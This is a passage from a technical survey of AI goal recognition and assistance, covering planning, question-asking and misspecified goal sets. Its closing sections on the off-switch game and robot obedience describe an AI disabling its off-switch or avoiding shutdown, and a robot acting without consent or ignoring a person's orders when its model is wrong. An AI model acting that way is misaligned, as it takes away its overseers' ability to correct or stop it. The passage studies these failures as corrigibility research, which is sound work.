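A cross-entropy of 1.98 means that the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 14%, while 12.23 means about one in 200,000. The PPO model approximates the Boltzmann model used throughout this report, so its poor result is a reason for caution about assuming that people are noisily rational. It built far faster than real people, and assistants trained with it or with the AlphaZero model did worst when paired with other models. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The researchers chose the piKL model trained on both kinds of session, which predicted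 actions almost as well as pure imitation and built at about the same speed as people.

### Results with simulated and real people

The final assistant trained with this piKL model. The researchers compared it with two assistants whose training was modelled on common methods for AI systems. One learned to predict a builder's next actions from 10,000 simulated sessions and acted only when it was confident, much like code autocompletion. The other started from the first assistant's network and learned to imitate the expert human helper.

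When the simulated person built alone, they took 245 actions and completed 90.0% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the person took 179 actions and the pair completed 92.6%, of which the assistant built about 26 percentage points. The autocompletion assistant saved the person only five actions, and the fine-tuned one saved four. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but it had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from. More demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

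Sixteen people then each built the same house five times in a user study. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human, in an order that varied between participants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. The design made recognition easier in one respect, because participants could see a transparent blueprint of the house and so gave the assistant more consistent evidence than a person who is still deciding what to build.

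### What separate predictions lose

Suppose a doorway has one block on each side. In half of the houses the assistant has learned from, both blocks are stone, and in the other half both are wood. The correct prediction for each block is therefore 50% stone and 50% wood. Multiplying the two predictions gives the wrong probabilities for the pair:

| Left and right | True probability | Product of separate predictions |
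|---|---|---|
| Stone, stone | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Stone, wood | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wood, stone | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wood, wood | 0.50 | 0.25 |

This error doesn't matter when each block is scored separately, since placing two stone blocks has an expected score of zero either way. It matters when the parts are useful only together. Suppose a correct pair earns one point, a wrong pair earns nothing, and each attempt loses 0.4 points. The true expected gain from placing two stone blocks is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, so the assistant should try. An assistant using the separate predictions would calculate $0.25 - 0.4 = -0.15$ and would not try.

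Predicting each part separately can also produce a house that nobody wants. If the door is equally likely to be in any of three places, the best guess for each place is a wall, with a probability of 2/3. An assistant that followed all three guesses would build a house with no door.

Once the person places stone on the left of the doorway, the assistant should be certain that the right side is stone too. A recognizer that updated each block only on evidence about that block would still give the right side a 50% chance of being stone. AssistanceZero can do better because its network recalculates every prediction from everything that has happened. The network can learn that the two sides match, even though its output cannot represent this relationship. The tree search benefits too, because it reruns the network on each new situation it simulates.

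### A prior learned from similar houses

These learned connections make $10^{400}$ goals manageable. If every block were equally likely to be any of the ten options, independently of the rest, watching the person build one wall would reveal nothing about the next. Any block the assistant placed would have a 10% chance of being right and an expected reward of $-0.8$, so the best assistant would do nothing. Real houses have straight walls, level roofs and repeated materials, so a few blocks can indicate what many others will be. Some help requires even less knowledge of the goal. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation as soon as the person has marked its outline.

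An assistant needs more than knowledge of what houses look like. The autocompletion assistant learned from the same collection of houses as AssistanceZero, but it built only 2.3% of the target. AssistanceZero was also trained to choose useful actions while it was still uncertain about the house.

The assistant hadn't seen the test houses before, so it hadn't simply memorised them, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. The experiments don't show how well it would help someone build a ship. Its network gives every arrangement of blocks some probability, so its hypothesis space includes ships, but it might keep predicting walls and a roof long after the person had started on the hull. A household assistant built the same way would need a large collection of realistic breakfasts and a simulated person who lays the table much as its user does.

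## Choosing how to help while the goal is uncertain

Someone walks into the kitchen wanting tea, coffee or pasta, and the robot hasn't yet identified which. If this person also uses the kettle to boil pasta water, all three goals need hot water from it, so the robot can switch it on before identifying the goal.

To compare this with the robot's other options, suppose that it has time for one job before the person starts. Getting out the right ingredients saves the person 30 seconds. Getting out the wrong ones costs them 20, because they have to put them away. Boiling the water saves 15 seconds whatever the goal. If the robot asks first, it will get out the right ingredients, but the interruption costs the person 20 seconds. With probabilities of 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.2 for pasta, the expected savings are:

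| Action | If tea | If coffee | If pasta | Expected seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get out the tea things | 30 | −20 | −20 | 5 |
| Boil the water | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ask, then get out the right things | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Boiling the water is the best choice here, but a change in circumstances can favour any of the others:

- Getting out the tea things is worth $50p - 20$ seconds, where $p$ is the probability of tea. It beats boiling the water once $p$ is above 0.7.
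- Asking is worth 30 seconds minus the cost of the question, so it beats boiling the water if the question costs less than 15.
- Waiting is best when everything else does harm. Suppose that the water is already hot, the three goals are equally likely, and the person is on the phone, so that a question costs 40 seconds. Getting out the tea things is then worth −3 seconds and asking is worth −10.

A more accurate recognizer doesn't always lead to better help. If it raises the probability of tea from 0.5 to 0.65, the robot should still boil the water.

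### Hidden-goal problems

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) formalises this choice as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. This is an assistance game in which the person picks a goal from a finite set, keeps it until the task ends, and takes turns with the assistant. The assistant can do nothing on its turn. It has a model of how the person acts when pursuing each goal, and this model need not assume that the person acts rationally.

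An assistant that knows the goal faces an ordinary planning problem, but one that doesn't has to plan for every belief it might hold later. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if the outcome of every action is certain. Their proof uses problems in which the person's actions reveal nothing useful about the goal until it is too late. They call these cases pathological because most people's actions do reveal something.

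They therefore define a narrower class, helper-action problems, with these conditions:

- Each action the person can take has a matching helper action, such as opening the door they are about to walk through.
- The reward is 1 if the person's next action matches the help, and 0 otherwise, so wrong help costs nothing.
- The person only takes actions that are acceptable for their goal, and always accepts help with an acceptable action.
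- Help has no other effect on what happens next.

Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the world is partly random. But a simple policy comes with a guarantee. It discards every goal that the person's actions have ruled out and keeps the prior probabilities of the rest. It then offers the help that is acceptable for the goals with the largest total probability. Its regret is the number of offers that the person doesn't accept, since an assistant that knew the goal would never make a wrong offer. The expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior:

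$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rejected offers}] \le -\sum_G P(G)\log_2 P(G)$$

This holds because each rejection rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so a goal with prior $P(G)$ can survive at most $\log_2(1/P(G))$ rejections. With 1,024 equally likely breakfast tables, the robot makes at most 10 wrong offers. With the uneven prior from earlier, in which 16 habitual breakfasts share 90% of the probability, it makes at most 5.1 on average. It makes at most four if the person wants a habitual breakfast and at most 13 if they want a rare one.

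No policy can do much better in general. Fern and colleagues give an example in which every policy makes at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ wrong offers on average, where $N$ is the number of goals. If the assistant uses a prior $Q$ when the true one is $P$, the bound rises by $\sum_G P(G)\log_2 (P(G)/Q(G))$. An assistant with a uniform prior makes at most $\log_2 N$ wrong offers, whatever the true prior is. If $Q$ gives zero probability to a goal that people have, the bound becomes infinite.

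The guarantee requires that wrong help carry no penalty, but in the kitchen, getting out the wrong ingredients wastes 20 seconds. It also requires that the person make no slips, since a slip could rule out their own goal. The Boltzmann model allows for slips, but under it no action ever rules out a goal completely, so this policy would never shorten its list. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For $10^{400}$ equally likely Minecraft houses, it allows 1,328 wrong offers, although a house has at most 576 blocks.

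### Assuming that the goal will soon be known

For problems outside this class, Fern and colleagues use an approximation known as QMDP. It scores each of the assistant's actions $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\sum_G P(G \mid O)\,Q_G(s,a)$$

where $Q_G(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ now and then giving the best possible help with goal $G$. The assistant can compute $Q_G$ by solving one ordinary decision problem per goal. In effect, it assumes that it will know the goal after one step.

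This assumption gives the robot no reason to ask questions. Suppose the kitchen robot has time for a second job. QMDP assumes the robot will know the goal by then and get out the right ingredients, which saves 30 seconds. Waiting now is therefore worth 30, boiling the water 45, and asking only 10. Asking always scores lower than waiting, by exactly the penalty for the question, because QMDP assumes the robot will learn the goal without asking.

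QMDP can still work well when people's actions quickly reveal their goals. Fern and colleagues tested two versions of their assistant on 12 graduate students. In one game, the assistant opened doors for a player who was crossing a grid to fetch something. The two versions cut the player's actions by 51% and 55%. An assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%, and one that opened doors at random by 25%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the savings were 54% and 64%. The less successful version tended to wait until one recipe was far more likely than the others. The researchers didn't let the assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that.

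Searching a few steps ahead with simulated players raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the cooking game, it made no clear difference.

A bigger problem is that evidence about the goal can arrive slowly. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *CAPIR*, built a computer-controlled dog that helps a player trap ghosts in a maze, and tested it with 20 people. On three of the five levels, teams with the dog finished about as quickly as teams with an expert human helper. On the fourth level, players could follow a path that might lead to any of three ghosts. The dog could not ask the player which ghost they were after and took several turns to work it out, longer than the human helper needed.

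### When a question is worth its cost

*Value of Information* (2026) gives the standard rule for deciding whether to ask. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action under the current belief $b$, and let $b_y$ be the belief after the answer $y$. The value of a question $q$ is then

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y[V(b_y)] - V(b)$$

and the assistant should ask if this is more than the question costs. In the kitchen, the best action without an answer saves 15 seconds and the best action with one saves 30. The question is therefore worth 15 seconds, so the robot should not ask if the interruption costs 20. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow a similar rule, and ask when even their best option risks a large loss compared with knowing the answer.

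Many systems instead ask whichever question most reduces their uncertainty, which can waste the person's time. If there are eight identical mugs in the cupboard, asking which one the person wants could yield three bits of information, but the answer wouldn't make the robot's help any more useful.

Asking is also less valuable when the person can quickly correct the robot. Suppose the robot gets out the tea things and the person can say "no, coffee", which takes them 5 seconds, after which the robot swaps everything itself in time. Getting out the tea things is now worth $0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 25 = 27.5$ seconds. Asking first would be worth only 25 seconds, even if the question also took just 5 seconds, because the person would always have to answer it but would need to correct the robot only half of the time.

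*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies this rule to requests in ordinary language, using a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each one. It then suggests questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much each question would improve its next action. REVOIR asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

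The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users, and about 50% without them. A language model that other researchers had trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did no better than REVOIR did without examples, although it asked 11 times as many questions.

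A second test used ambiguous factual questions, and simulated users could correct wrong answers in only one of its two versions. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for every other method. Giving a language model more time to reason didn't have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, but its answers were not consistently better. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because of what it allows the assistant to ask next. The researchers have not yet tested it with real users.

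### Choosing when to look

Watching someone can also take a household robot away from its own work. *Active goal recognition* means deciding when to observe a person as well as what to infer from the observations. In an example from *Active Goal Recognition*, a person walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors, and only the robot can open it. At each step, the robot can work and gain 10 points, look at the person and lose 2, or try to open a door. It gains 100 points for opening the right door once the person is standing at it, and loses 100 for a wrong attempt.

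Looking early reveals little because the person could still be heading for most of the doors. The best policy is to work for a few steps and then look. If the person has stopped at a door, the robot opens it. If not, it goes back to work and looks again later. This policy earned 205 points on average. A robot that could always see the person, with no penalty for looking, earned 223, one that only worked earned 157, and one that only served the person earned 68. The program that computed these policies could not handle problems with more than about 6,000 states, so larger tasks would need an approximate method.

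### Combining instructions with actions

People often tell an assistant what to do without stating their goal. An ambiguous instruction can still be strong evidence when the assistant combines it with what the person has done. In the original kitchen example, where pasta water goes in a pan, the prior was 0.4 for tea, 0.2 for coffee and 0.4 for pasta. Suppose that the person switches on the kettle and says "Could you get the jar?" They might mean the instant coffee or a jar of pasta sauce. Say that someone would ask this with probability 0.3 if they wanted either of those, and 0.01 if they wanted tea. With $\beta = 1$, the posteriors are:

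| Evidence | Tea | Coffee | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle only | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Request only | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The action alone favours tea and the request alone favours pasta, but together they favour coffee.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that makes this kind of inference. CLIPS assumes the person has a plan for both of them and mentions a few of its important steps. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out such a plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person's words would be as a summary of it. CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of the person's actions. Like Goldman, Geib and Miller's model, it doesn't count its own actions as evidence, so it won't take its own standing still as a sign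 that the person needs no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in which a player wanted one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors. The player moved and then gave one instruction, such as a request for a red key when there were several. CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when only the instruction was used and 0.31 when only the actions were used. A group of 100 people scored 0.67 on the same problems. The player and assistant took 26% longer to reach the gem when the assistant used only the instruction, and 68% longer when it used only the actions, than when it used both.

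In one problem, the player asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both gems the player might want, and the other leads to only one of them. CLIPS unlocks the door that leads to both, for the same reason that the kitchen robot boils the water. But it chooses actions with QMDP, which assigns no value to asking which door the player means. It also scores every goal on a list, and no problem had more than 12 goals.

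### People who act to be understood

So far, the person's actions have been evidence of the goal only because they serve it. But people can also choose actions to show an assistant what they want. Researchers call this pedagogic behaviour, and call an assistant pragmatic if it takes this into account when interpreting actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this can make a large difference.

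In their example, a person adds one block to a stack of two, and then a robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side of the stack, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants A should start at the side, and someone who wants B can start in either place.

Ordinary inverse optimal control infers a goal by assuming that people act as they would if they were alone. If shape A has a prior of $b$, and the person places a block at the side, the posterior for A is at most

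$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

however rational the robot takes the person to be. With $b = 0.25$ this ceiling is 0.4, so the robot still expects B and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B. Whenever $b$ is below one third, nothing the person does will get them shape A.

Now suppose the person considers how the robot will react. Someone who wants B does better to start on top, because a block at the side leaves some chance that the robot will add a second one there. A robot that expects this can take a block at the side as proof of A. The person loses nothing by signaling this way, because both first moves were otherwise equally good for B.

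Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best strategy for the rest of the task under two conditions. Each goal must have its own signals that are not the best choice for any other goal, and using them must not make the result worse than working with a robot that already knew the goal. The computing time is proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to the person and the robot.

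The first condition means there can't be more goals than actions. Someone with ten breakfast items has only ten first moves, too few to signal which of 1,024 possible tables they want in one step. The second condition may also be rare. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* studies the reverse case, in which a robot makes its own goal clear to an observer, and finds that clearer plans are generally less efficient.

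The proof also assumes that the person is perfectly rational. If shape A has a prior of 0.1 and the robot's own $\beta$ is 1, then by the formulas a block at the side raises A's probability to only 0.14 when the person's $\beta$ is 1, and to 0.22 when it is 3. The probability doesn't pass one half until the person's $\beta$ is about 10.

A pragmatic robot can also do worse than an ordinary one if the person isn't trying to signal. With the same prior of 0.1 for A, an ordinary robot that takes people to be fully rational always builds B and is right 90% of the time. A pragmatic robot is right every time if people signal. If they don't, those who want B start at the side half of the time, and the robot then builds A, so its success rate falls to 55%. More than about 78% of people would have to signal for the pragmatic robot to do better. The news readers in Waern and Stenborg's study gave little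 thought to what the computer should know, so a designer can't assume that people will signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of criticism that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, because it reacts more strongly to what they do.

### How much recognition adds

An assistant that gets no answers, instructions or signals can still combine goal recognition with help that suits several goals. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, tested this in a simulated building with locked rooms. An actor has to find coloured keys and open matching doors to reach its goal. A helper can carry keys, open doors and walk through walls. In one example, the actor needs 17 steps alone, but 11 if the helper opens the blue door first.

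The helper updates its probabilities by checking how directly the actor is moving towards each key or door, and how well that key or door fits an efficient route to each goal. For each job it could do, it calculates how many steps the job would save the actor under each goal, weights those savings by the goals' probabilities, and adds them up. It then starts on the job with the highest total. This is the same calculation as in the table for the kitchen example, except that the helper can't ask the actor anything.

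The researchers compared this helper with four simpler ones on 500 problems with two to six possible goals. They also tested how well each helper coped when the actor sometimes moved at random. The table shows the average number of steps the actor needed:

| Helper | No random actions | 20% random | 40% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 75.3 | 112.5 |
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 50.4 | 64.3 | 103.4 |
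| Treats all goals as equally likely | 44.4 | 51.8 | 69.1 |
| Commits to one goal after six actions | 44.6 | 59.6 | 84.3 |
| Commits once a goal is probable enough | 42.5 | 59.6 | 64.1 |
| Keeps updating its probabilities | 40.8 | 50.6 | 65.4 |

When none of the actor's actions were random, the full method saved 13.7 steps, and the actor finished sooner in 65% of the problems. But the helper that used the same rule for choosing jobs while treating all goals as equally likely still saved 10.1 steps. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from choosing help that was useful on average, not from recognizing the goal. When a fifth of the actor's actions were random, recognition saved only about one extra step, and committing to a single goal was worse than not recognizing goals.

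Shen and colleagues describe their method as the best at every level of randomness, but the helper that commits to a probable goal did slightly better when 40% of the actor's actions were random. That result may be an error, since the same helper needed more steps, 69.3, when only 30% were random. The experiment made recognition easier than it would be in a home, because the actor's true goal was always on the helper's list and, apart from the random actions, the actor followed the kind of efficient plan that the helper expected.

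## When the true goal is not among the candidates

In the tests with locked rooms, the actor's true goal was always on the helper's list. A household robot has no such guarantee, because nobody can list everything a person might do in a kitchen. If the list leaves out what the person wants, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the goals on it.

### The assumption in the definitions

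*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) states the closed-set assumption explicitly. Suppose a recognizer's library contains plans for hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque, and it observes someone getting a gun. Only hunting and robbery include that step, but the person may have a reason that isn't in the library. Kautz therefore adds the assumption that the library is complete, which lets the recognizer conclude that the person is hunting or robbing a bank.

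Next, the person goes to a bank. Kautz also assumes that all observed actions belong to one plan unless there is reason to think otherwise, so the recognizer infers a robbery. It would infer the same about someone who cashes a cheque on the way to a hunting trip.

Kautz points out that probabilistic recognizers make such assumptions implicitly, because they treat their hypotheses as exhaustive and mutually exclusive. Kautz accepted the assumption because a recognizer that could also construct new plans would have infinitely many to consider. The theory therefore covers only stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list every way of achieving a goal.

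Later definitions by Pereira and colleagues and by Gusmão and colleagues require the hidden goal to be in the candidate set. In their 2024 paper on linear programming, Meneguzzi and colleagues define the observations as part of a plan for one of the candidates, and remark that this "bakes into the definition" the presence of the true goal. In test problems that follow such a definition, "none of these" is never the right answer.

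Recognizers published in 2026 still depend on the assumption that the true goal is among the candidates. Elhadad and colleagues name a closed, known set of goals as a limitation of GRAIL, which learns one policy per goal. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) presents a recognizer for moving people and vehicles and describes the fixed list of destinations as the recognizer's most restrictive limitation.

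### How a recognizer becomes sure of a wrong goal

Suppose the person in the kitchen is sterilising baby bottles, but the robot considers only tea and pasta, which it thinks equally likely at first. Each action the person takes has a probability of 0.2 if they want tea and 0.1 if they want pasta. Every action therefore doubles the odds in favour of tea:

| Actions seen | Probability of the actions if tea | Probability of the actions if pasta | Posterior for tea |
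|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.00001 | 97.0% |
| 10 | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | 99.9% |

After ten actions the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the robot assigns a probability of 99.9% to a goal that the person doesn't have. Yet if the person had five possible actions at each step, tea would predict the behaviour no better than a random guess, which would also give each action a probability of 0.2. The posterior doesn't show this, because dividing by the total in Bayes' rule keeps only how the candidates compare with each other.

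The true goal, sterilising bottles, had a prior of zero, so no action could raise its probability. Even a tiny prior would have prevented the error. If someone sterilising bottles would always take exactly these actions, a prior of one in a million would have made sterilising about 20 times as probable as tea after the tenth action.

Statisticians describe the general result with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts data from another. If $P(a)$ is the true probability of action $a$ and $P_G(a)$ is its probability under candidate $G$, the divergence is

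$$D(P \,\|\, P_G) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a)}{P_G(a)}$$

For the person sterilising bottles, the divergence is 2.32 bits per action for tea and 3.32 for pasta. This one-bit difference doubles the odds of tea over pasta at each step. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk, in 1966, with the first study of how the posterior behaves as data accumulate when the truth is not among the candidates. In a modern version, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth, however large that divergence is.

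These theorems need further conditions, which *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) illustrates with examples. They also usually assume independent observations from a single distribution, whereas each action a person takes in a kitchen changes what they can do next. But the figures in the table don't depend on these theorems, because they come directly from Bayes' rule.

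The recognizer can become just as confident when no candidate is closest to the true goal. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes how a Bayesian can become strongly convinced of one of two equally bad models. Suppose a person wants both tea and pasta, but the robot assumes they have a single goal. Each action is equally likely to favour tea or pasta, by 4 to 1 in either case. After 100 actions, there is a 76% chance that one kind outnumbers the other by at least four, which leads the robot to give one of the goals a probability of at least 99.6%.

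The harm this does depends on how much the help for the wrong goal differs from the help the person needs. If the person wants honey and the robot's ten breakfast items don't include it, the closest candidate will probably be the right table without honey, and most of the robot's help will be useful. With the baby bottles, the candidate that predicts the most similar behaviour is tea, so the robot fetches a mug, which the person doesn't need.

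### Seven kinds of misspecification

A missing goal is only one way for the robot's model to be wrong:

| What is wrong | Example | What the robot sees |
|---|---|---|
| A goal is missing | The person is sterilising bottles | Actions that fit every candidate badly |
| A feature is missing | They want tea, but quietly, because a baby is asleep | Slow or roundabout ways of doing familiar things |
| A goal is too coarse | They want mint tea, and the list has only "tea" | A good fit until they choose a tea bag |
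| The goal changes | They give up on tea and make coffee | Actions from one plan, then from another |
| There are several goals | They are making tea and pasta | Actions from two plans, mixed together |
| The model of the world is wrong | The kettle is broken | Repeated or roundabout actions |
| The model of the person is wrong | They always boil water in a pan, out of habit | Repeated or roundabout actions |

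Several of these look the same in the data. Suppose the person wants tea but starts by putting a pan on the hob. They may be avoiding the noise of the kettle because the baby is asleep, or the kettle may be broken, or they may always make tea this way. With the original kitchen's priors and $\beta = 1$, the robot gives pasta a probability of 64% in all three cases. To tell the explanations apart, the robot would have to see what the person does when the baby is awake, or after someone has repaired the kettle, because watching this one morning more closely won't separate them.

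A change of goal can look like pursuing two goals at once, at least until the person returns to the earlier task, but the two cases need different fixes. Suppose each action favours the person's current goal by 2 to 1, and they change their mind after ten actions. A recognizer that assumes a fixed goal then needs ten more actions just to return to even odds. If it allows a 5% chance of a change before each action, the odds never rise above about 19 to 1, and it favours the new goal after three actions towards it. But this recognizer would treat someone making both tea and pasta as repeatedly changing their mind.

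A missing goal is hardest to detect when the candidates include a coarser version of it, because the person's actions fit the coarser goal too. For example, a robot might correctly infer that a person wants tea but bring the wrong kind because "mint tea" is not among its candidates. Checking how well the best candidate predicts the person's actions can reveal a missing goal, but here it gives no warning until the person reaches for the mint.

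### Domain models with gaps

Researchers have studied wrong models of the world separately from missing goals. Pereira distinguishes incomplete models, whose designer doesn't know exactly what some actions require or do, from approximate models that a program has learned from data. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018) illustrates incomplete models with a gas burner that may or may not need someone to press a spark button.

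Their designer marks each doubtful precondition or effect as "possible". With $K$ such marks there are $2^K$ versions of the domain, so 20 marks give more than a million. To avoid going through them all, the recognizer ignores possible preconditions and assumes that every possible helpful effect occurs. It then looks for landmarks in the resulting optimistic domain, and keeps those that depend on a possible effect separate from the definite ones. As the person acts, it also checks the observed actions for landmarks it missed. A goal's score is the share of all these landmarks that the person has achieved.

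Pereira and Meneguzzi report that this method was fast and accurate at most levels of incompleteness, on problems they made by removing information from complete domains. The method still requires the true goal to be on the list, and it also requires the true domain to be one of the $2^K$ versions. For example, if the designer doesn't mark the kettle as possibly broken, the method won't allow for that possibility.

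### Errors measured in 2026

As GRAIL's park example showed, a wrong model of the person can ruin recognition even when the true goal is on the list. A wrong model of how people and vehicles move can do the same. Anschel and Keren tested recognizers on simulated agents and on recordings of real traffic. Their own method, WoRD, uses a neural network that has learned how agents move. For each destination, it generates paths that fit the observations so far, and it weighs the destinations by how well those paths fit. They compared it with OWR, which follows the agent with a separate filter for each destination and relies on a hand-written model of motion, and with a neural classifier that predicts the destination directly. They counted a recognizer as confidently wrong at any moment when it gave at least 92% to a wrong destination:

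| Recognizer | Best guess right, simulation | Best guess right, pedestrians | Confidently wrong, simulation | Confidently wrong, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWR | 81% | 31% | 11% | 48% |
| Classifier | 88% | 57% | 25% | 51% |
| WoRD | 85% | 66% | 5% | 17% |

The simulation here is the easiest one, with three destinations. Anschel and Keren attribute OWR's fall of 50 percentage points to its model of motion, which doesn't match real pedestrians. But the real intersections were also harder because people heading for different exits shared the same path for longer, and even WoRD lost 19 points, so the wrong model probably doesn't account for all of OWR's drop.

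When the true destination is missing from the list, Anschel and Keren report that OWR becomes confident in a wrong one, while WoRD becomes more uncertain. Uncertainty is safer for an assistant, which can then wait or ask. But when a recognizer gives each of three destinations a probability of one third, the true one may be missing from the list, or the recognizer may not have seen enough yet.

### Why uncertainty should make an assistant accept correction

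An assistant with a wrong idea of the goal can still be safe if the person can stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that an assistant has a reason to let this happen as long as it is uncertain about what the person wants. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The argument has these premises:

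1. The robot's objective is whatever is good for the person.
2. The robot gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative.
3. The person knows $U$ and switches the robot off exactly when it is negative, and the robot knows this.
4. Proposing costs nothing, the game has one round, and the robot has no other way to learn about $U$.

Proposing is therefore the best choice, because the person lets a good action go ahead and the robot avoids the harm of a bad one.

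People make mistakes, so the third premise is too strong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a person who errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of proposing over the better alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises with $U$, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the person's decisions reflect what is good for them, and less when it is sure of the answer and expects to be overruled. For example, an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

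A wrong hypothesis space can remove the uncertainty that this argument needs. Suppose the robot could pour the boiled water into a teapot. This is worth 10 to someone who wants tea and −30 to anyone else, who would have to boil more. The table gives the robot's own estimates before and after the ten actions that made it sure of tea:

| Choice | Tea at 50% | Tea at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Pour at once | −10 | 9.96 |
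| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose, if the person is always right | 5 | 9.99 |
| Propose, if the person is wrong 1% of the time | 4.8 | 9.89 |

At 50% confidence, the robot does best to propose unless it expects the person to be wrong at least a quarter of the time. At 99.9%, it pours without asking even if it expects the person to be wrong only 0.3% of the time. The person, who is sterilising bottles, would have said no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and leave the effects of misspecification to future work. Building in extra uncertainty has a drawback, because in their simulations a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful.

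The other premises can fail too, even with a correct list of goals. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the AI system have different information, the best strategy sometimes has the system avoid shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists these weaknesses and the need for calibrated uncertainty.

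### Orders that no candidate explains

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot must infer the weights from the orders. If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, acting on its inferences works better on average than always obeying, and the robot comes to disregard exactly the mistaken orders.

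If the robot's model lacks a feature that the person cares about, sensible orders also look like mistakes. Suppose there are three mugs, and the robot describes each by its size and how well it keeps tea hot. One mug is worst on both, one is in the middle and one is best. Whatever weights the person puts on these features, the middle mug is never the single best choice. The person asks for it because it was a present from their daughter. The robot's model has no feature for that, so it brings a different mug every time they ask.

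In simulations by Milli and colleagues with ten actions and ten features, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred in the safer direction, obeying more than a robot with the correct model, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer should include too many features rather than too few. However, each yes-or-no feature added to a combinatorial goal space doubles the number of candidate goals.

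A wrong rationality coefficient did less harm, at least for a robot that ignores its prior and uses the weights that make the orders most probable. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on the person's predicted orders as doubling every weight, so a wrong $\beta$ rescales the robot's estimates without changing which action is best. For a fully Bayesian robot, a wrong $\beta$ can change the best action, because $\beta$ determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

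### A sign error that no instruction can correct

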